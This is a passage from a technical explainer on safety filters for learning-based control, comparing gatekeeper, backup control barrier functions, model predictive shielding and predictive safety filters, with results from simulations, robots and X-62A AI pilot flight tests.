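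A gatekeeper filter must therefore make sure the machine follows the stretch the filter simulated. Agrawal and Panagou do this by storing the whole valid run as a *committed trajectory*, which the machine follows until a new candidate passes. The version in Kim and colleagues' comparison instead calls the task policy again at each step, which gives the same result if the policy is deterministic and the model is exact. That version would not be safe for a reinforcement learner that explores by picking some actions at random, unless the filter stored those actions.

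### The backup control barrier function: adjusting the action

The third rule never hands control to the backup. It uses the barrier condition from the opening section, which in its general form is

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0.

Here h is zero or positive on a safe set, as before, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as the α(h) = γh used in the opening section. The hard part is finding a suitable h. It has to account for the limits of the motors, so the distance to the nearest obstacle is not enough.

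The backup provides one. Let h(x) be the smaller of two margins, both measured on a simulated backup run from x: the closest that the run comes to breaking a rule, and how far inside S₀ it ends. This h is zero or positive exactly on R. For the car, the run is closest to the wall when the car stops, so

h = d − v²/(2a).

At 50 m and 20 m/s, h is 10 m. With α(h) = h, the condition limits the acceleration to at most −2.5 m/s², the same value the hand-derived barrier gave in the opening section. For a machine with no such formula, the filter computes h from the simulation.

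The minimum of many margins has kinks, where its derivative doesn't exist. The filter therefore imposes the condition separately on a number of points along the run and on its end. It then solves a *quadratic program*, an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear conditions:

minimise ‖u − u_task‖², subject to the barrier condition at every sampled point of the backup run.

Computers solve such problems quickly. With a suitable α, the backup's own action meets all the conditions, so the program always has a solution. Treating the points separately makes the limit somewhat stricter than necessary. For the car at 50 m, it lowers the limit from −2.5 to about −2.7 m/s².

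The filter also has to compute how each point on the backup run would shift if the current state changed slightly. The direct method solves n + n² differential equations for n state variables, or 156 for a quadrotor with 12. Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, work backwards along the run and solve only 2n equations, or 24 for the quadrotor. Both numbers are far smaller than the 10²⁴ grid points needed to compute the quadrotor's full safe set.

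### Which states each rule leaves alone

To compare the rules, Kim and colleagues define the *filter-inactive set*, the states where the filter passes on the task policy's action unchanged. A state is in this set under shielding if the candidate with T_S = Δt is valid, and under gatekeeper if at least one candidate with a positive T_S up to T_H is valid.

By the first theorem, gatekeeper leaves the task policy alone in every state where shielding does, as long as Δt is no longer than T_H. Shielding is the special case of gatekeeper that tries only one switching time, T_S = Δt. If shielding accepts a state, the candidate with that switching time is valid there. Gatekeeper's search includes that candidate, so it finds a T_S* of at least Δt and accepts the state too. The slip-road example shows that the converse is false.

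The relation to the barrier method is weaker. Gatekeeper accepts a state x in R if the barrier filter is inactive at x and at all nearby states in R. Under the barrier filter, the machine stays among those nearby states for a short time after x, so it moves exactly as it would under the task policy alone. The barrier filter always keeps the machine in R, so the task policy alone also keeps it there for that short time. The backup can recover from anywhere in R, so the candidate "task policy for that short time, then backup" is valid.

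The theorem excludes states at the edge of the set where the barrier filter is inactive. At these states, the filter may leave the current action unchanged but start altering actions immediately afterwards, so there is no stretch of task policy for gatekeeper to certify. The proof also allows the stretch to be as short as necessary, but a real gatekeeper checks no stretch shorter than Δt and could miss a shorter one.

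Both theorems concern single states. A machine soon reaches different states under different filters, so the theorems alone don't determine which filter lets it finish a task sooner or keeps the policy in control for longer. Kim and colleagues used simulations to find out.

### In the hallway and on the highway

In the first scenario, a robot has to reach the far end of a hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway sweeps through it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, and starts again from the left each time it reaches the end. The only refuge on the way is a pocket in the side wall. The task policy drives straight to the goal. The backup drives to the pocket and waits there, or stays put if the robot is already at the goal.

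In the second scenario, a car drives at 10 m/s along a clear lane of a five-lane highway, and the task policy keeps it there. The backup moves the car to a designated empty lane, crossing a lane that contains a moving vehicle. The car model has eight state variables and includes tyre forces.

| Filter | Hallway: task policy in control | Hallway: goal reached | Hallway: computing time | Highway: task policy in control | Highway: computing time |
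|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 10.33 ms | 60.8% | 27.90 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.31 ms | 67.5% | 2.64 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.86 ms | 100% | 3.63 ms |
| Gatekeeper, candidates tested in parallel | 87.5% | yes | 1.30 ms | 100% | 2.97 ms |

In the hallway, the shielding and barrier filters had to keep the pocket within reach at all times. They sent the robot back whenever the obstacle approached, so it never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once while the obstacle passed. Gatekeeper then found a candidate in which the robot could continue and still end up safe, and let the robot proceed.

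The highway result has a similar cause. Once the car draws level with the neighbouring vehicle, it can no longer escape by changing lanes. Shielding therefore changes lanes before then, although nothing is wrong in the car's own lane. Gatekeeper never intervened, because at every search it could certify the full six seconds of straight driving.

All the filters finished each update within the time allowed, which was 100 ms in the hallway and 50 ms on the highway. Gatekeeper's search takes longest when the long candidates fail. This happened often in the hallway, where it might have to try about a hundred candidates. The candidates are independent, so a parallel processor can test them together and remove nearly all the extra time.

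These results are good evidence that a fixed switching time can hurt performance, but weaker evidence of how much it usually does. The figures average only five simulated trials per scenario, with random starting conditions for the robot. Panagou, who helped devise gatekeeper, is also an author of the comparison. In both scenarios, the backup is a poor choice at the moment when the other two rules must use it. The control percentages also overstate how much the barrier filter intervenes, because a tiny correction counts the same as a complete override.

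Gatekeeper's advantage in the hallway also depends on a long forecast. A candidate there can last 22 s, with 10 s of task policy and 12 s of backup, and the filter needs a prediction of the obstacle's position throughout. That prediction is easy for a simulated obstacle moving at constant speed, but not for a pedestrian. Kim and colleagues note that gatekeeper behaves almost like shielding when T_H is short or the set of switching times is coarse.

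### More than one way out

How much freedom each of the three filters gives the task policy depends on the backup, and a poor backup shrinks R for all of them. In another example from Kim and colleagues, a robot flies past a disc-shaped obstacle. The task policy passes above the disc, and the backup steers to a line below it. Turning down too early would take the robot into the disc, so shielding and the barrier filter reject many states from which the robot could fly past safely. Gatekeeper recovers a good part of these states, but a better backup would have helped all three filters.

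The simplest fix is to have several backups and permit any state from which at least one of them works. In the hallway, shielding would have allowed the same dash as gatekeeper if it had a second backup that drives on to the goal and stays there. Gatekeeper in effect uses the task policy as its extra backup.

In *A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Janwani, Daş and colleagues (2023) gave a tracked robot with a human driver three backup manoeuvres. Near an obstacle, the robot could turn away and drive forwards, back off in a straight line, or turn towards the obstacle and reverse. These manoeuvres lead to different places, so the best one depends on where the driver wants to go. A neural network estimated the driver's intention from the last 0.75 s of motion and commands, and selected the matching backup. After training on 19,000 data points labelled by the driver,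 it picked the same backup as the driver 97% of the time.

The safety guarantee holds even if the network chooses the wrong backup, because the filter switches to a new backup only if the current state already meets that backup's barrier conditions. A wrong choice can still frustrate the driver. When the real robot drove around a traffic cone, the filter used all three backups in one run and the robot kept its distance. Some of the backups stopped the driver from reaching the goal when used alone, but the combination never did. Janwani and colleagues don't report the number of runs.

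Another approach enlarges S₀, so that the backup has less far to go. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) computes in advance a larger set from which an extended backup can reach the original S₀, and uses that set as the new target. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) enlarges the target while the machine is running, using stretches of backup trajectories. Next comes a more flexible idea, which is to let a program learn the manoeuvre itself. (Filters that plan a new backup by optimisation at every step are the subject of the next section.)

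### Learning a better backup without losing the guarantee

A neural network can safely serve as the recovery policy for the same reason that Bastani can leave that policy unproved. A state counts as recoverable only if a simulated run from it stays within the safety constraints and ends in S₀, where a proven controller takes over. A bad network fails this test in most states, so it adds few states to R, but it can't add one that isn't recoverable.

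Rabiee and Safari's method, RLBUS, uses this to train a backup while the machine is operating. It starts with hand-designed backups and adds a network as another backup. At first the network contributes almost nothing, and the hand-designed backups define the permitted region. As the network improves, the region grows, the task policy can explore further, and the network gets training data from the new states.

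They tested RLBUS on a simulated pendulum with two hand-designed backups, one holding it upright and one holding it out sideways. The task was to hold the pendulum at 0.8 radians (46°) from upright, an angle outside both backups' regions. After 100 training episodes, the learned backup's region included that angle. Neither the ordinary barrier filter nor RLBUS allowed a violation during training, but the task policy earned more reward with RLBUS. An unfiltered learner repeatedly violated the constraints. The pendulum has only two state variables, and the filter had an exact model of its dynamics.

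Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, tried a learned backup on larger problems. They trained it before the task policy, giving it a score of β^N, with β slightly below 1, if it reached S₀ safely in N steps, and zero otherwise. With β = 0.99, arriving in 50 steps scores 0.61 and arriving in 100 scores 0.37. The network learns to arrive safely first and quickly second. Speed matters because the filter simulates only T seconds, and a recovery that takes longer doesn't count.

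Yun and colleagues then trained a task policy with a backup barrier filter built on this manoeuvre. One task was to steer a simulated vehicle along a winding line that repeatedly leaves the permitted lane. The other was to fly a quadrotor with ten state variables through a vertical loop whose top lies above a forbidden height. A safe policy can't follow either path exactly, so the tracking error measures how close it gets to the edge of safety. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 test episodes per trained policy.

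| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Loop: safe episodes | Loop: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| Barrier filter, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Harm budget, no filter | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |

In the lane, the learned backup let the policy track the line about as closely as the harm-budget method did, but without leaving the lane. It enlarged the recoverable region by roughly 40%, from 0.23 to 0.33 on Yun and colleagues' measure. With a longer simulation, that region covered 98% of the maximal safe set on the slice they examined. For the quadrotor, the share of relevant states the backup could recover from rose from 60% to 84%. Near the ceiling, where the loop is most demanding, that share nearly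 doubled, from 35.5% to 69.3%.

The few violations under shielding in the lane happened when the filter ran at intervals, the same problem Borquez found in the grid-based filter. How shielding ranked against the barrier filter with a hand-designed backup also differed between the two tasks, so Kim and colleagues' ranking of the two rules isn't universal either.

On one graphics processor, training the backup took 14 minutes for the vehicle and 40 for the quadrotor, and each filtered decision took less than a millisecond. The computation per decision grows with the cube of the number of state variables, much more slowly than exponentially. But the guarantee holds only if the system starts inside R and its dynamics are known and deterministic. A learned backup may be more sensitive to model errors than a plain stop, because training rewards it for using everything the model allows.

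### Keeping a plain stop

In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) keep the backup simple and instead train the task policy to work well with it. Their robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2, uses a laser scanner to navigate among obstacles. The backup reduces the robot's commanded speed to zero. The filter checks that the robot could stop in time by testing 120 laser readings at each of 20 future moments, a total of 2,400 conditions.

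A quadratic program with that many conditions took 30.5 ms per decision. Cinun and Hu merge the conditions into a single one with a *soft minimum*,

−(1/κ) · log(sum of e^(−κc) over all margins c),

where κ is a positive number that sets the sharpness. The result is never larger than the smallest margin, so if it is positive, every condition holds. With one linear condition left, a formula gives the nearest permitted action, and the time falls to 2.5 ms. The price is some extra caution. With κ = 20, for example, 2,400 equal margins would produce a value 0.39 below the true minimum.

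With the trained policy and filter, the real robot reached the goal in 22 of 30 trials on one obstacle course and 23 of 30 on another. With the best rival method tested on hardware, it reached the goal in 19 and 5 trials, respectively. In simulation, the trained policy and filter had a success rate of 98.8% on a course similar to those used in training and 61.4% on the most unfamiliar one. The other episodes all ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary.

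Cinun and Hu prove a safety theorem, but only for a simplified robot that moves smoothly in a plane under a filter that acts continuously. The actual filter sends commands to a walking robot ten times a second, senses at most 5 m ahead, and checks the stopping path only at sampled moments. Stopping is about as simple as a backup can be, but more than a third of the runs on the hardest simulated course failed.

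## The predictive safety filter: planning a new backup at every step

A fixed backup protects the machine only in states where that one manoeuvre works. In the slip-road example, braking in a straight line could no longer save the car, but turning onto the slip road and stopping there would have. A *predictive safety filter* replaces the fixed manoeuvre with an optimiser that searches at every step for any sequence of actions that ends somewhere safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger designed it in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) so that any reinforcement learning algorithm could run unmodified on a machine with safety limits.

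The method comes from *model predictive control*, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, and plans again from the new state. The filter plans only how to stay safe and leaves the task to the learned policy. This is generally easier than planning how to do the task well, which is what an ordinary predictive controller does.

### What the optimiser solves

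Suppose the machine is in state x and the task policy proposes the action u_task. The filter looks for N actions, u₀ to u_(N−1), that

minimise ‖u_task − u₀‖

subject to five conditions:

- **x₀ = x.** The plan starts from the machine's current state.
- **xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ).** Each planned state follows from the one before according to the model f, so the plan contains only motions that the machine can make.
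- **xᵢ in C and uᵢ in U.** No planned state breaks a rule, and no action exceeds what the motors can deliver.
- **(xᵢ, uᵢ) in Z.** The plan stays among the states and actions for which the model is reliable.
- **x_N in S₀.** The plan ends in a *terminal safe set*, where a simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on.

Only the first action appears in the objective. The later actions serve to show that the first one is safe, so the optimiser can choose them freely. If some complete plan begins with u_task, the minimum is zero and the filter applies u_task unchanged. Otherwise it applies the action nearest to u_task that can begin a complete plan.

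The car is driving straight at the wall at 20 m/s, each step lasts 0.1 s, and the policy proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s². The filter does nothing until the wall is 43.2 m away. At 42 m it lets the car coast but not accelerate, at 41 m it makes the car brake at about 2.5 m/s², and at 40 m it makes the car brake fully. It intervenes as late as the switching filter, but its correction grows as the wall gets closer.

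The terminal set S₀ can be small because the filter can also certify states outside it from which it finds a safe plan into the set. A fixed backup's run is one of the plans open to the optimiser, so with the same S₀ and planning time, a predictive filter can certify every state that the fixed backup can recover from, and usually more, provided the optimiser finds the plans that exist. The filter still cannot certify a state that needs longer than the planning time to reach S₀, just as a fixed backup is limited by its simulation time.

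*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* points out that a terminal set S₀ computed in advance for one arrangement of obstacles may not be valid in another. Standing still is safe among fixed obstacles, but a machine that can't stop needs a new S₀ whenever the obstacles change.

### Why a plan is always available

Suppose the filter has found a plan of 20 actions and the machine carries out the first. If the model is exact, the machine is now in the plan's second state, and the remaining 19 actions still lead to S₀. The filter may not find another plan of 20 actions, but it can always fall back on one of 19. Wabersich and Zeilinger's algorithm works as follows:

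1. Look for a plan of the full length N. If there is one, apply its first action.
2. If there isn't, look for a plan one step shorter than the last one, and apply its first action.
3. If the length has shrunk to zero, the machine is in S₀, and the terminal controller takes over.

The filter tries step 1 again at every update, so the task policy regains its influence as soon as a full-length plan exists. If the machine has a complete plan at the start, it therefore always has one, whatever the task policy proposes.

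The filter may be unable to find a full-length plan because Wabersich and Zeilinger don't require the terminal controller to keep the machine inside S₀. They only require it to prevent any violation after the machine enters S₀. If the controller does keep the machine inside, the filter can add one of the controller's actions to the 19 that are left to make a new plan of 20. The full-length problem then always has a solution, a property called *recursive feasibility*.

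For most nonlinear machines, the optimiser can get stuck at a poor plan or fail to find any plan, even when one exists. Starting each search from the remainder of the previous plan makes this less likely.

### Leaving room for model error

With an inexact model, the machine ends each step slightly away from the planned state, and the rest of the old plan may no longer be safe. The filter allows for this by planning within tighter limits. If we scale every limit to 1, the state planned for i steps ahead may use only 1 − εᵢ of it, where

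εᵢ = ε · (1 − (√ρ)ⁱ)/(1 − √ρ).

The number ε sets how much room the filter reserves for one step's error. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how fast feedback can correct a deviation, with smaller values meaning faster correction.

The formula reserves exactly the room that the next plan will need. After a step with some error, one possible new plan is to steer back towards the old one, deviating from it by at most (√ρ)ⁱ·ε i steps later. A state that was i + 1 steps ahead is now i steps ahead, so its limit has loosened by εᵢ₊₁ − εᵢ, which is also (√ρ)ⁱ·ε. The new plan therefore stays within the limits. The filter never has to compute the feedback that steers back, because the proof only requires that such feedback exists.

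Wabersich and Zeilinger estimate the possible error for each state and action, and let plans pass only through those where it is small enough. This is less cautious than reserving room for the largest error anywhere. As the learner collects data, the estimates improve and the filter allows plans through more states. This method replaces the fixed set Z.

Their theorem states that for every ε there is a bound on the model error such that, if the errors stay below it and the machine starts with a complete plan, the machine obeys all its limits at all times with a probability of at least p. Here p is the probability that the error estimates hold for every state and action at once. Because this guarantee covers the whole run, it is stronger than the quadrotor's 95%, which applied to each state separately. However, it requires an equally strong claim about the model. A revised version of the paper,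 *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), gives the guarantee for a finite number of steps.

The theorem shows that suitable values exist but doesn't give them. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest drawing random starting states and models, simulating the filter on each, and reducing the permitted error until every run obeys the tightened limits. They also used random simulation to choose the values for their own example, so in practice the guarantee depends partly on sampling.

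*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) describes a filter that uses a neural network as its model and relaxes the limits into *soft constraints*, which the optimiser may violate for a penalty. This keeps the problem solvable when no plan satisfies every limit, but a solution no longer proves that the machine is safe. The filter also enlarges S₀ with states from which earlier searches succeeded. It discards solutions that violated a constraint, removes outliers, and draws a polytope or an ellipsoid around the remaining points. This is a heuristic, because a state between two safe ones isn't necessarily safe.

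### A pendulum that must not overshoot

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated half-metre pendulum that had to swing from hanging (0°) to upright (180°). Its angle had to stay between −60° and 185°, so it could overshoot upright by at most 5°. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the pendulum had to build up speed by swinging back and forth. The learner started with a little data from near the hanging position.

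The filter planned 20 steps of 0.05 s, or one second ahead. Each plan had to end with the motor off and the pendulum within 30° of hanging straight down, moving at no more than 30° per second. The pendulum can leave this set of states, since if released at 30° it soon moves faster than 30° per second. But with the motor off it never swings beyond about 31°, far from the −60° limit.

With ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the formula lowers the upper limit of 185° to 181° for the next step, 149° for ten steps ahead and 114° for 20 steps ahead. The tighter limits on later steps make little difference here, because every plan has to return to the bottom anyway. A plan of 58 steps would be impossible, because the tightening would leave no allowed range by the end. Planning further ahead therefore doesn't always give the policy more freedom.

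The task policy applied full torque in one direction and then the other, and only had to learn when to switch. After eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion, it brought the pendulum upright without violating the limits. The filter intervened less often as its model improved. Without the filter, the same policy violated the limits.

This is an easy learning problem, with two state variables and one number to find. The revised paper adds a simulated quadrotor with all 12 state variables, which learns to approach a landing position quickly. A 20-step plan for the quadrotor has 20 × (12 + 4) = 320 numbers, because each step has 12 states and four inputs, whereas a full grid would need 10²⁴ points.

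### Chattering

Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, define an ideal filter as one that keeps the machine safe with the smallest total change to the policy's actions over all future time. Nobody can build it, because the policy's future proposals aren't known. The predictive filter minimises only the change to the current action, so it lets the machine run up to the safety boundary and then makes a large correction. Repeating these corrections makes the machine chatter, as a switching filter can.

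Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) point out in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* that this chattering can also endanger the guarantee. Engineers estimate the model's error from test runs, and rapid reversals of the controls may produce larger errors than occurred in those runs.

Their remedy is to count the corrections over the next M steps:

minimise the sum of w(j) · ‖π(xⱼ) − uⱼ‖² for j = 0 to M − 1,

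where π(xⱼ) is the action that the task policy would propose j steps from now. The weight w(j) was 0.85ʲ in their tests, so the tenth action counted 23% as much as the first. Squaring favours several small corrections over one large one. If we ignore the weights, one correction of 8 units costs 64, while four corrections of 2 units cost only 16. The constraints are the same as before, so the safety proof still applies.

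The filter gets the future proposals by simulating the policy on its model. This works for a neural network but not for a human driver, whose future commands the filter would have to estimate another way.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried the filter on a simulated cart and pole with three task policies, two of them trained by reinforcement learning. Compared with the one-step filter, it reduced the rate of change of the commands by up to 73% and the largest correction by up to 52%. The model was very accurate, so chattering can occur even with an accurate model. The researchers chose starting states from which the one-step filter could keep the cart and pole within limits, so the test compares smoothness and doesn't show how often either filter fails.

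### Tests on real machines

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0. By their count, this was the second time anyone had used a predictive safety filter on a real robot. The task policy, a conventional controller, was set to move the drone 1.5 m to either side of its starting point at up to 0.94 m/s. The limits were 0.75 m and 0.5 m/s, so an unfiltered flight exceeded both. The filter ran 25 times a second and planned ten steps ahead. The team flew each version five times.

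| Average per flight | One-step filter | One-step filter with smoothing | Five-step filter | Ten-step filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of the commands (unfiltered: 2.59) | 30.26 | 15.86 | 13.69 | 6.18 |
| Total size of the corrections | 2.96 | 2.67 | 2.51 | 2.03 |
| Largest correction | 0.46 m | 0.44 m | 0.42 m | 0.30 m |
| Steps with a correction, out of 497 | 76 | 299 | 175 | 194 |

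Near the boundary, the drone oscillated by 16.3 cm with the one-step filter and 3.6 cm with the ten-step filter. But the ten-step filter altered the command in 39% of steps, compared with 15% for the one-step filter. Its total interference was still smaller, so whether it is less restrictive depends on the measure.

With both filters, the drone also stayed well short of the position limits. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues attribute this to the strict speed limit and the large model error, which they measured as the biggest gap between predicted and actual motion in their test flights. Allowing for that error left the drone less space to fly in.

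The version with smoothing in the table uses a remedy from the earlier robot test, in which researchers at ETH Zurich applied a predictive filter to miniature race cars. *Chronos and CRS* (2022), which presents a small car and control software for such experiments, includes a racing filter of this kind and ran it both in simulation and on a real car. Its objective adds a penalty for every change in the planned commands:

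minimise ‖u₀ − u_task‖² + the sum of ‖uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁‖² over the plan,

with a weight on each term. A race car needs smooth steering, but the penalty applies even when nothing is wrong. On the simulated cart, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had a controller follow a rapid but safe back-and-forth path. The filter with the smoothing penalty pulled the cart off that path, while the one-step and multi-step filters left it alone.

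### Safe but stuck

A filter that stays as close as possible to an unsafe proposal can also bring the machine to a halt. If the policy keeps driving towards a wall, the closest safe behaviour is to stop in front of it. Jun and Joa (2026) studied this in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, using a simulated car park with four possible destinations. They trained one policy for each destination and combined them into a task policy with four candidate paths, each weighted differently.

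The study compared three filters. The first followed only the candidate with the highest weight. The second filtered each candidate separately and chose the result with the best predicted reward. The third, the study's own, treated the candidates as a single probability distribution over paths and looked for the safe path with the highest probability density, so it could switch to another destination when a wall blocked the preferred one. The filters were tested in 50 scenarios with such a wall and 50 without, planning one or two seconds ahead.

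| Cars that reached a destination, out of 50 | Wall, 1 s plan | Wall, 2 s plan | No wall, 1 s plan | No wall, 2 s plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite candidate only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Each candidate separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| All candidates as one distribution | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

No car collided under any of the three filters, so they were equal on safety alone. Jun and Joa's filter succeeds partly because it can choose the destination, which would otherwise be the task policy's job.

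Their filter also has no terminal set, and Jun and Joa acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee recursive feasibility. The simulation hardly tests this weakness, because its car can change to any speed between 0 and 3 m/s within a tenth of a second and so can stop almost at once. A heavier or faster vehicle could reach the end of a two-second plan with no safe way to continue.

### The computing burden

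The filters covered so far do their hard computation at different times, as Schoellig and colleagues explain in their October 2026 review.

| Filter | Work in advance | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Value function on a grid, growing exponentially with the state variables | Look up the stored value |
| Control barrier function | A function that meets the barrier condition, often hard to find for nonlinear machines | Small optimisation over one action |
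| Model predictive shielding | A backup manoeuvre and a safe resting condition | Simulate the backup once |
| Predictive safety filter | A small terminal set | Optimisation over a whole plan |

Planning is a quadratic program when the machine is linear and its constraint sets are flat-sided. The problem is harder for a nonlinear machine, and the solver is not guaranteed to find the best plan. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' simulations, the multi-step objective increased the time to solve each problem by about 7% for two steps, 22% for five and 60% for ten.

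In Kim and colleagues' comparison, simulating a fixed backup took 1.3 to 2.6 ms per decision. Jun and Joa's filter took about 80 ms on a fast desktop computer, for a car with only four state variables. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the tests used different computers and problems. Filtering the four candidates separately took an average of 237 ms with the wall and 351 ms without it, which is too slow for a car that needs a new command every 100 ms.

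If a new plan arrives late, the machine can avoid a crash by following the rest of its last plan, provided the model is accurate enough. The task policy has no control over the machine during that time.

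## AI pilots and safety limits on the X-62A test aircraft

Researchers have tested predictive filters on a small drone and miniature cars. The X-62A VISTA is a full-size, two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out experimental flight controls. A modern safety filter has flown on it, supervising human pilots. In a separate programme, learned agents flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed jet, under a much older form of protection.

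### Learned agents in a real dogfight

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to develop AI pilots. AI agents from four developers first flew the X-62A in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with a safety pilot on board, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In September 2023 the aircraft flew mock combat against a human-piloted F-16.

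The agents learned to dogfight by reinforcement learning in simulators. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that they controlled the stick, rudder and throttle. The F-16 is unstable by design, so a flight computer turns stick movements into control-surface movements that keep the jet flyable. The agents received their opponent's position and motion as data, whereas a combat aircraft has to work these out from its own sensors.

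### The safety trips

The X-62A's safety system dates from the late 1990s. The Air Current describes it as a set of "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the jet and gives control to the safety pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) lists quantities the system can monitor, including airspeed, roll rate, the load on the airframe, the deflection of the control surfaces and the angle at which the wing meets the air.

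The system is a switching filter with a latch, since the agent stays disconnected until the crew re-engages it. Auto GCAS acts at the last moment, whereas the trips confine experiments to a smaller envelope than the F-16 can fly, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip things still look bad at first and "then they slowly get better". The system is conservative by design, and every intervention interrupts the experiment.

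Sources disagree about where the trips are. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes them as part of the AI agents and says they also help prevent collisions and improper weapons use. The Air Current and Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues place them in the aircraft, outside the experimental controller. The location matters because a limit inside an untrusted policy may fail along with the policy. Gray's account supports the trips being in the aircraft, since he describes a system that predates the agents and that the team left unchanged.

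### What 21 flights can show

The Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports 21 test flights and over 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. TWZ adds that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily. The safety trips helped make this pace acceptable. Gray said every flight test counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. Sha and colleagues' 1995 pendulum demonstration relied on the same principle.

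The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If 1,200 mph was their closing speed, as seems likely, they were just over a second apart. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* (2025), an account by one of the developers, lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet among the limits for stopping a fight.

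Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI during the dogfights. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said that pilots hadn't needed to take control in the earlier flights either, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. This is evidence that the pilots found the agents' behavior acceptable. It is weaker evidence about how often the agents came near a limit, because a trip disconnects the agent without anyone touching the switch. None of these accounts includes the number of trips.

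The sample is also small. If the chance of a takeover were the same on every flight, 21 flights without one would still be consistent with a chance of up to 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. (Air & Space Forces Magazine places the 21 flights before the dogfights, while TWZ's count runs to September 2023, so the total may be slightly higher.) The software also changed almost daily, so no single version of an agent flew that many flights.

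Training also helped keep the agents within safety limits. Hefron said that the early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, and that engineers added them before the live flights. In early test flights, pilots found that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule linking its closing speed to its distance from the opponent, which engineers added to the training. An agent that has learned to respect the limits needs fewer corrections from a safety filter, so flying it is a poor test of the filter.

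Later agents still flew in ways a pilot would not. Aerospace America describes Have Remy, a project in which at least five agents tried to evade simulated missiles during about half a dozen X-62A flights in autumn 2025. One agent turned left by banking right and pushing on the stick, which lifted the crew out of their seats, where a pilot would have banked left and pulled. An airframe limit applies to both manoeuvres, but the tuning of Auto GCAS might not suit such an agent.

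### Guardrails: mixing two commands

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes September 2024 flight tests of a gentler filter, Guardrails, on the X-62A. Guardrails mixes the incoming command with a backup controller's command, giving the backup more weight as the danger grows, rather than disconnecting the task policy at a limit. The tests covered limits on the load on the pilot (0.2 to 4 g), limits on altitude (18,700 to 22,700 feet in one test) and a *geofence*, a line on the map that the jet must not cross.

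The backup is a level turn through 180°, which takes the jet away from the fence without changing its height. In a steady level turn at bank angle φ and speed V, the load n (in g) and the turn's radius R are

n = 1/cos φ,  R = V²/(g · tan φ).

At 200 m/s, for example, a 60° bank needs 2 g and gives a turn radius of 2.4 km, while a 75° bank needs 3.9 g and gives 1.1 km. A 4 g limit rules out much tighter turns, which also restricts how the pilot can fly near the fence. A jet flying straight at the fence must begin its turn at least 1.1 km away, and further in practice because it needs time to roll.

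Guardrails repeatedly simulates the backup turn from the jet's current state. From the simulated run it computes the same margin h as the backup control barrier function, which is zero or positive exactly on the recoverable set R. It then applies

u = (1 − λ) · u_pilot + λ · u_backup,  with λ = e^(−βh),

where β is a positive number that the designer chooses. When βh is 3, the backup's command has a weight of 5%. At βh = 1 the weight is 37%, and at h = 0 the backup has full control.

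The safety argument works even if the mixture isn't a sensible manoeuvre. To leave R, the jet would have to cross the edge, where h is zero and only the backup acts, and the backup never takes the jet out of R. The theorem assumes that the model is exact and that the incoming command doesn't jump when the jet's state changes slightly.

Mixing also saves computation. Guardrails uses a model with eight state variables, so computing the backup barrier function's derivatives directly would mean solving 72 equations. Mixing needs only the simulated run, which takes eight equations. Guardrails is less abrupt than a switching filter, but it is not least-restrictive, because λ never quite reaches zero and the filter therefore starts to act before it has to.

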